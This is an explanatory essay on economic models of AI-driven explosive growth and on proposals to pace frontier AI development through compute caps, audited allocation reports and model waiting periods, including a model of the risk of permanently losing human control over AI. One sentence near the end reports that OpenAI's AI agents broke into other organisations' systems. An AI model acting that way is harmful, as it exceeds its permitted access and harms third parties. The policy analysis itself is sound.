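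Growth could also exceed 30% without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough to build. With American figures for capital and labour, the condition is

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The cost of an AI worker here is the purchase price of its hardware, not a year's rent. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that it would be about $15,000 if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. A saving rate of 20% would then be enough, and the world already saves about 27%. If an AI worker cost $50,000, the required saving rate would be 46%.

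This formula assumes that depreciation is far below 30% a year, which may be wrong for chips. If AI workers depreciate at 30% and other capital at 5%, the required saving rate at $15,000 rises from 20% to about 34%, more than the world saves now. If each AI worker also needed a $20,000 robot, the required saving rate would be 36% even with low depreciation.

The remaining argument is that AI might take over many tasks within a few years and greatly raise output, even if growth then slowed. For growth to average 30% a year over a decade, output would have to rise about 14-fold.

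Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more serious objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth. They think governments could prevent such growth by restricting AI, but only if they cooperated worldwide for a long time, even as the cost of training AI kept falling. They find it a weaker objection that people will insist on goods made by other people, because those who raise it may underestimate AI that can flexibly replace human workers.

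Another objection is that some inputs, such as land, are in fixed supply. Suppose these inputs earn 10% of all income. A thousandfold increase in capital would then halve output per unit of capital, and the doubling time in the fastest case above would rise from 1.5 years to 3.5. If they earned 30%, the doubling time would rise to more than 50 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people who raise this objection rarely calculate how much growth could occur before these limits become binding. In this example, the result depends heavily on the fixed inputs' share of income, which could change as AI finds substitutes for scarce materials.

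They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They warn against confidence either way because the argument applies economic models to conditions nobody has observed.

### How GATE divides output and compute

Erdil and Besiroglu's condition takes the saving rate as given. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) calculates how much a society should invest in AI and how it should use the resulting compute.

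An imaginary planner makes every decision to maximize a typical household's satisfaction from consumption over time, discounting future satisfaction by 5% a year. At each moment, the planner divides output among consumption, AI chips, research on better chips, research on better software, and other capital such as buildings.

The planner also divides compute between inference and training, which increases the number of tasks AI can do. At the default settings, AI can do 10% of tasks at first. It learns no new ones until training runs reach roughly 4 × 10³⁰ operations, adjusted for better software. The largest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁵. Beyond the threshold, each tenfold increase in operations adds about 15% of all tasks, until AI can do all of them at about 10³⁶·⁵ operations.

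Inference can partly make up for too little training. If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than the largest so far, AI can still do it with 100 times as much inference. If existing training is sufficient, the inference compute assigned to a task determines how many AI workers can do it.

A worker on the hardest task needs a billion times as much compute as one on the easiest. The planner can't just run more workers on the easy tasks, because the economy needs output from every task. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.61. At that value, if workers on one task each need ten times as much compute as those on another, the planner assigns the more demanding task about a quarter as many workers but two and a half times as much compute in total.

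People who lose their tasks to AI move to the remaining ones, which makes those tasks less of a bottleneck. If AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks and capital stayed the same, output would rise by 50%. If the people who used to do those tasks also moved to the others, output would rise by 95%.

Under GATE's default assumptions, adding chips at a rate of 50% of the existing stock per year costs nearly four times the normal price per chip, and adding them at 100% costs ten times as much as normal. Yet the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 without any such jump in prices. The defaults may therefore be too pessimistic about a build-out on today's scale, though they could be right for one that takes a tenth of world output.

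Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, at their model's default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then added three obstacles: investors ignore most of the benefits of research, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks, and people can't move to new tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

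The model's dates are much less believable. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The planner also invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Even in 2026, actual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work a little sooner would be worth trillions. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between the planner's investment and actual investment as some evidence that the world is investing too little. It is also evidence that the model is missing something investors can see. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

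*GATE* lets AI replace people in physical jobs without robots, an important omission that Epoch AI's 2025 announcement of the model acknowledges. As a result, the model overstates how easily the economy can grow. It also leaves out AI's effect on technology outside computing, which makes its growth too slow. Its planner has no competitors, so the model can't show what happens when a developer keeps its best AI for its own research. Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, points out that the people who control research spending ignore its benefits and harms to others.

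A commenter on *On not feeling the AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that GATE has only one consumer good. If AI made films almost free but haircuts stayed expensive, people would spend a growing share of their money on haircuts, and using more AI labour to make films would add little to growth.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reaches very different results from GATE's, although its model also lets machines take over tasks in both production and research. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti calculated that output would be only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than if growth had stayed constant.

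They call tasks "weak links" because a shortage of any one of them holds back the whole economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at lightning speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If machines could do an unlimited amount of the work that now accounts for a share *s* of output, total output would rise by a factor of

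[1 / (1 − *s*)]^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies this to office work and other cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third of GDP.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Rise in output from unlimited cognitive labour |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 (close to GATE's default) | 84% |
| 0.75 | 238% |

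The same AI workers could therefore either raise output by a fifth or more than triple it, depending on how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. Unlimited AI labour in software, which is about 2% of GDP, would raise total output by only about 2% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

In March, Jones and Tonetti lowered their elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3 and published new results for two scenarios. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, output in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

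| | GATE, default | Jones and Tonetti, past pattern | Jones and Tonetti, computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.61 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pace of automation | Depends on training compute | 1.7% of people's remaining tasks a year at first | About 4% a year at first |
| Investment | Planner chooses; 24% of output for AI alone in 2025 | 20% of output, plus a fixed share for research | 20% of output, plus a fixed share for research |
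| Growth | 23% in 2027 | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, but the pace of automation and the investment rate matter too. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, they take about 35 years to take over half of the tasks people do now. And because the share of output invested is fixed, society can't respond to better AI by investing a larger share in chips and robots, which is the main thing GATE's planner does.

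Jones and Tonetti probably have the better argument on elasticity. GATE's default value comes from studies of how easily whole economies replace workers with machines. Those studies also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, which both models count separately, so GATE's default is likely too high.

Their estimate of the pace of automation is weaker. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share of each task machines did in different decades, an approach they call "heroic". Halving the estimated pace would cut their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical data end in 2023 or earlier, so they contain little evidence about AI agents.

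Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by around 2030. If machines could do every task that growth requires, the remaining weak links would be things like energy rather than the difficulty of replacing people. According to the post, the fastest scenario in Jones's more recent work reaches 13% growth by 2040, so the gap between their estimates has already narrowed.

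If even a few essential tasks always need people, growth eventually slows again. Suppose machines do unlimited amounts of 95% of the work. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises only 3.6-fold, and growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In their scenario based on past automation, this future looks almost the same as full automation for the first 75 years, so nobody could tell from early growth figures which to expect.

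RAND, an American research organisation, reached results between these extremes. It simulated one world in which AI only assists people and another in which AI can fully replace them. Annual growth averaged 3.8 percentage points higher with full replacement, though the median difference was 2.6 points. If growth would otherwise be 3%, the average difference would cut the doubling time from 23 years to about 10. RAND treats its estimate as an upper limit because it assumes that developers make such AI safe and deploy it successfully.

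### Can industry reproduce itself?

Robots that build robots would remove the weak link that Bayesian Investor considers most important. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how this might happen. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example by using an earpiece to tell an inexperienced person how to install a machine. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Later, robots would replace the workers, and with roughly today's physical technology, the robots and factories could make a full copy of themselves about once a year.

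As a rough check, the capital equation implies that with 5% depreciation, factories would need to produce about $0.74 of output a year per dollar of capital to double each year, even if they reinvested everything they made. That is roughly three times the world average. A factory that now runs 60 hours a week could close most of that gap by using robots to run all 168 hours, which a single shift of people can't do. But robots wear out faster when they run constantly, and a real industry would have to sell some of its output to pay for materials and land.

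Construction time could slow this growth a great deal. Epoch AI's paper on GATE cites a study of 635 chip factories that took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. If new capital produces nothing for the first *d* years, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy

*g* + depreciation = saving rate × output per unit of capital × *e*^(−*gd*)

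A two-year delay cuts growth in the fastest hypothetical case from 45% to 25% and raises the doubling time from 1.5 years to 2.75. In the middle case, the doubling time rises only from about 6 years to 8. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays made little difference to growth in their model, but a delay matters more when an industry could otherwise double in less time than it takes to build a factory.

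Money may become a limit before land or raw materials do. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers used most of the world's AI chips, growing their compute fourfold a year would require AI investment to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even just doubling each year would bring investment to $32 trillion in 2032, slightly more than the whole world saves now. AI would have to speed up economic growth well before then to pay for this. In 2026, spending on chips and data centres already took most of the large cloud companies' operating profits.

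AI workers also need electricity. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that each would use one kilowatt. At that rate, the 70 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects the world to add in 2028 would support 70 million AI workers, equal to about 2% of the world's labour force of 3.6 billion. Matching the whole labour force would take 3,600 gigawatts, about the average output of all the world's power plants today. If better software cut the compute needed per worker to a tenth, this would fall to 360 gigawatts, so research on software could partly replace investment in power.

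Heat is a much more distant limit. GATE caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, based on the best efficiency that today's type of chip could reach and 1% of the energy the Earth gives off. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 could do about 5 × 10²⁹. Capacity could double about 28 times before reaching the cap, which would take 17 years even at the recent pace of one doubling every seven months.

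### Which allocations lead to a slow takeoff?

Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. If each dollar of capital produced $0.33 of output a year and capital depreciated by 5% a year, the world would have to save 67% of its output to double it in four years. If it saved 25%, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $0.89 a year. So investment is unlikely to produce even a four-year doubling unless AI also makes capital much more productive.

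Whether the four-year doubling comes first depends on how suddenly growth speeds up. Suppose the continuous growth rate rises by the same factor *f* every year. The four years before the first one-year doubling then contain enough growth for a doubling of their own if

1/*f* + 1/*f*² + 1/*f*³ + 1/*f*⁴ ≥ 1

which is true as long as *f* is no more than about 1.93. In other words, a takeoff is slow if the growth rate less than doubles each year. At the fastest pace that still counts as slow, the economy would take almost five years to go from 3% growth to doubling annually.

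If owners assign nearly all AI workers to consumption goods over a decade, output reaches a higher level but may never double in a single year. If they instead move AI workers gradually into chips, power and robots, annual growth would stay between 20% and 100% for several years, so output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. In Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario, a smooth curve through their growth rates shows output roughly quadrupling in the four years before its first one-year doubling.

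An economy in which AI directed most human workers could fail the test for a slow takeoff. If total output rose tenfold in three years after little or no growth, it would double in the first 11 months, with no four-year doubling beforehand. This would require companies everywhere to reorganise almost at once. If they reorganised over ten years instead, the same tenfold rise would mean output doubled about every three years, and the takeoff would be slow.

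If a developer kept its AI workers for research and then released them all at once, the jump in output would depend on weak links, the tasks that limit output even when other tasks are done in abundance. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited cognitive labour would double output only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were at least 0.63. At their value of 0.3, output would rise by at most 19%, however long the developer had held the workers back.

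Even if the research produced designs for better robots, someone would still have to build the robots. In the simple model where AI output adds to human output, a takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition only if AI output more than triples each year. With a two-year construction delay, a robot industry that reinvested all its output could triple each year only if each dollar of capital produced more than $10 a year. A takeoff led by robots would therefore probably be slow, unless AI also found ways to build factories in months.

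## Could governments or developers change the allocation on purpose?

A developer can slow AI progress without switching off any chips by moving some from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers or making AI safer. This leaves capability research with fewer AI workers and experiments.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development, according to IFP, an American think tank. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents often attack measures that its supporters don't want. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* soon suggested requiring developers to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable.

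### Dean and Larsen's proposal

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how such a rule could work. Each developer would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it took. The developer would sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the totals. The table shows the paper's illustrative figures.

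| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| All work that improves capabilities | 66% | 20% |

The last row is slightly higher than the first because it includes work for customers that the developer later uses to train its models. A cut from 66% to 20% would roughly halve the pace of AI progress under the earlier assumptions for the software feedback loop. In a blog post of the same name, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. They think a year is probably too short to make AI safe, and would use the time to negotiate a more lasting agreement.

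Customers would get about 2.7 times as much compute, but developers' revenue would rise much less, because all of them selling more at once would push prices down. If the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, close to the short-run estimates of Demirer and colleagues, prices would fall by 59% and revenue would rise by only 9%. At an elasticity of 1.5, revenue would rise by 39%. Developers would therefore have a reason to resist the rule even though their chips stayed in use.

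Capability research is also hard to define. A tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning could make the model safer, but it could also be used to train a more capable model. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline. To help outsiders judge how a developer classifies its work, each report would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the developer had not counted as capability research.

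The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal avoids some of these judgements by making developers publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A developer that used the compute reserved for safety on capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefits with its competitors. However, safety researchers might then avoid testing the company's newest methods, because publishing the tests would reveal those methods. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5% for safety and raise it to 25% if the research proved useful.

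Developers don't yet keep the records that an auditor would need. Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute relied on rough labels for a single week. Better records would also help enforce other rules. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that even a delay in using new models is hard to enforce if a developer has compute that nobody monitors.

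### Should customers or researchers give up compute?

A developer can get compute for more safety research by taking it from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two options in a model of a takeoff that begins when AI can do all coding and ends when it is better than top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

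The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At any moment,

monthly risk = (risk from using AI + risk from improving it) × *e*^(−*S*)

where *S* is the amount of safety knowledge. The risk from using AI builds up with time, so it increases if progress slows down. The risk from improving AI depends on how far capabilities advance, not on how long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. If *H* is the monthly risk added up over the whole takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

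Gan's baseline allows customers to lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from AI during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The table shows what could be achieved in exchange for this loss if capability research kept its 50% share throughout.

| Safety research's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of capability gains, then 5% | 52% |
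| Over a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Customers provide all the extra safety compute in these cases, so AI progress doesn't slow down. The fall from 75% to 51% comes entirely from doing more safety research, most of it early. Knowledge gained early reduces risk for the rest of the takeoff. Customers also lose less if they give up compute at the start, when AI is less capable and there are fewer chips.

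If the compute comes from capability research instead, the most dangerous systems arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time. Near Gan's baseline, this reduces total risk by 25% more than taking the same amount from customers. But it also delays the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months for each percentage point of compute taken. After the takeoff, developers no longer need chips for capability research and could use them to serve customers.

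Taking chips from customers does less harm than taking them from capability research if customers can use the research chips as soon as the takeoff ends. Their share would then jump to 95%, so they would lose a lot if taking chips from research delayed the takeoff. If the research chips don't suit customers' work, customers lose less from a delay, and taking chips from research does less harm. In the baseline, the two options do equal harm when customers' share after the takeoff is 63.5%.

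In either case, Anthropic may lose less by taking compute from capability research than from other uses. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share-sale filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, a small cut causes so little delay that researchers should give up some compute whatever happens later. But the 73% also includes free users and other internal work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

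Evidence about demand also supports taking compute from researchers. Gan's baseline implies a price elasticity of 2, well above Demirer and colleagues' short-run estimates. At an elasticity of about 1.3, customers would lose so much from having less compute that taking it from capability research would do less harm, regardless of what happened to the chips afterwards. Large safety programmes would also need to take some compute from research, because each additional cut hurts customers more than the last.

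### What the fall to 51% depends on

The 75% starting point is an example from the AI Futures Project, which said it was very uncertain about how hard AI would be to control. If the probability at full speed were 25%, Gan's best plan would reduce it to 14%.

The model also assumes that safety research works very well. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict limits on risk could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause before the takeoff, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. On this estimate, normal safety work halves all later risk about every eight months. Half of this progress needs no compute set aside for safety, for example because developers learn from watching their models in use. If safety research were much less productive, moving compute to it would help much less.

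The case for doing safety work early relies on two more assumptions. The first is that a given share of compute produces as much safety knowledge at the start as at the end, when the developer has eight times as much compute. The second is that better AI makes capability research up to ten times as fast but doesn't speed up safety research. If AI helped with both, safety researchers might do better to wait for more capable AI workers. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that slowing AI down is more valuable late in the takeoff, because more capable AI can help with safety.

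Finally, in Gan's baseline the danger ends when the takeoff does, which amounts to assuming that AI still under control at that point can make later systems safe. In one variant where the danger continues, a constant plan with the same cost to customers leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The baseline is therefore more useful for deciding who should give up compute than for predicting how likely a catastrophe is.

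### Amodei's waiting period

A government could also limit which models researchers use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. During the wait, the developer could use the new model to serve customers or study its safety, but researchers building later models would keep using the previous one. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

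Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait, which could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed its next model by six weeks and is moving over 100 employees to safety work.

The table combines estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. Both sources use models from the AI Futures Project, so their estimates aren't independent.

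| Waiting period | Delay to AI that can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The delays are short because the previous model is only slightly less capable. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model matters even less, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, when the driver should stop.

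A waiting period has a larger effect when AI improves faster. At today's pace, a 60-day wait leaves researchers using AI that is two months behind. If AI improved six times faster, the same wait would put them a year behind by today's standards. A cap on research compute, by contrast, slows progress as soon as it takes effect. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and favours combining the two if that were politically possible.

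### Would these rules favour the largest developers?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that large AI companies would help write rules that they could afford to follow but smaller competitors could not.

The waiting period gives large developers no obvious advantage, since a newcomer whose models are behind the frontier would not have to wait. But Amodei's plan also includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company. These may cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, and so take up a larger share of the small developer's budget.

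A cap on research could hurt newcomers more than established developers. Z.ai spent 95% of its compute budget on R&D in early 2025, when it had little revenue. If the law allowed only 20% of compute to go to capability research, a company like that would have to find many more customers or leave chips idle, whereas Anthropic already has customers waiting for more capacity. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but those developers could then catch up with the leaders, which might weaken the leaders' support for the rule.

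### What would it cost to slow down?

Slower AI progress would also delay its benefits. Customers might get more AI workers this year but less capable ones next year, and patients might wait longer for a cure that only better AI could find. IFP therefore suggests deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous, and moving compute and staff away from them only once they pass a set threshold. It doesn't think the evidence justifies such a shift yet.

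Countries that don't join could catch up. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States could slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a similar Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. If both started by using 66% of their compute for capability research and the American company cut its share to 20%, their research would go at about the same speed, so the American company would keep its lead but stop extending it.

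The lead might still shrink if Chinese developers copied American models or stole their designs. Parrack responds that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security. They might also lose less time than it seems by slowing down, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

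Even if China caught up in AI quality, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. That would help in many fields, but less in a race where the first country to develop much better AI gains a decisive advantage. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary.

A single company faces the same problem within its own country. If Anthropic moved chips from research to serving customers while OpenAI did not, Anthropic would earn more at first but might soon have the worse model. Audited reports would let each company check that the others were also slowing their research, which could make each more willing to slow its own.

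### Paying for valuable uses

Caps and waiting periods limit AI research but don't determine which customers get the chips. A government can shift chips towards research with large spillovers by funding it.

IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests AI models, receive at least $84 million a year and sign contracts with developers for safety and security work. The contracts could pay for compute for researchers who try to make AI follow its developers' intentions. But $84 million is about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized compute spending in late 2026, so the agency would need far more to change the overall allocation. IFP also suggests that philanthropists fund prizes for better ways to verify how companies use AI.

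A government can promise to buy the result instead of paying for the work. Take the earlier example of a drug that is worth $10 billion to patients but would lose its developer $600 million. If AI labour made up 30% of the $2.6 billion development cost, subsidising all of that labour would cost $780 million and turn the loss into a $180 million profit. A promise to pay $780 million for an approved drug would have the same effect if the company were sure of success. If the company had only a 50% chance, the government would have to promise about twice as much, but it would pay nothing if the drug failed.

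Purchase commitments work best when the government can describe in advance what it wants, such as a vaccine against a particular disease. A company can then decide how many AI workers to use and how much to spend on trials. Grants are better for basic biology, where nobody knows what the useful discovery will be. They may also suit repairs to widely used software, because a government can't easily list the flaws it wants fixed before anyone has found them.

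Neither kind of payment necessarily slows AI research. If a health agency rents AI workers while chips are scarce, the rent goes up and the least profitable users give up their chips. Those users may be insurers or online shops rather than AI researchers. A tax on research compute would have a more direct effect, but tax officials would have to define capability research, which is difficult and which auditors would also have to do to enforce a cap.

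A cap and public funding could work well together. If Anthropic moved 32% of its roughly $40 billion of annual compute spending from research to customers, as in Dean and Larsen's example, it would free compute worth about $13 billion a year. A government that bought a tenth of this at cost could employ about 100,000 AI workers in medical research, at $12,500 each. It would probably have to pay several times as much at the prices customers paid in 2026, though the extra supply would push those prices down. Whether that many AI workers would be worth the money would depend on how many experiments and trials they could run.
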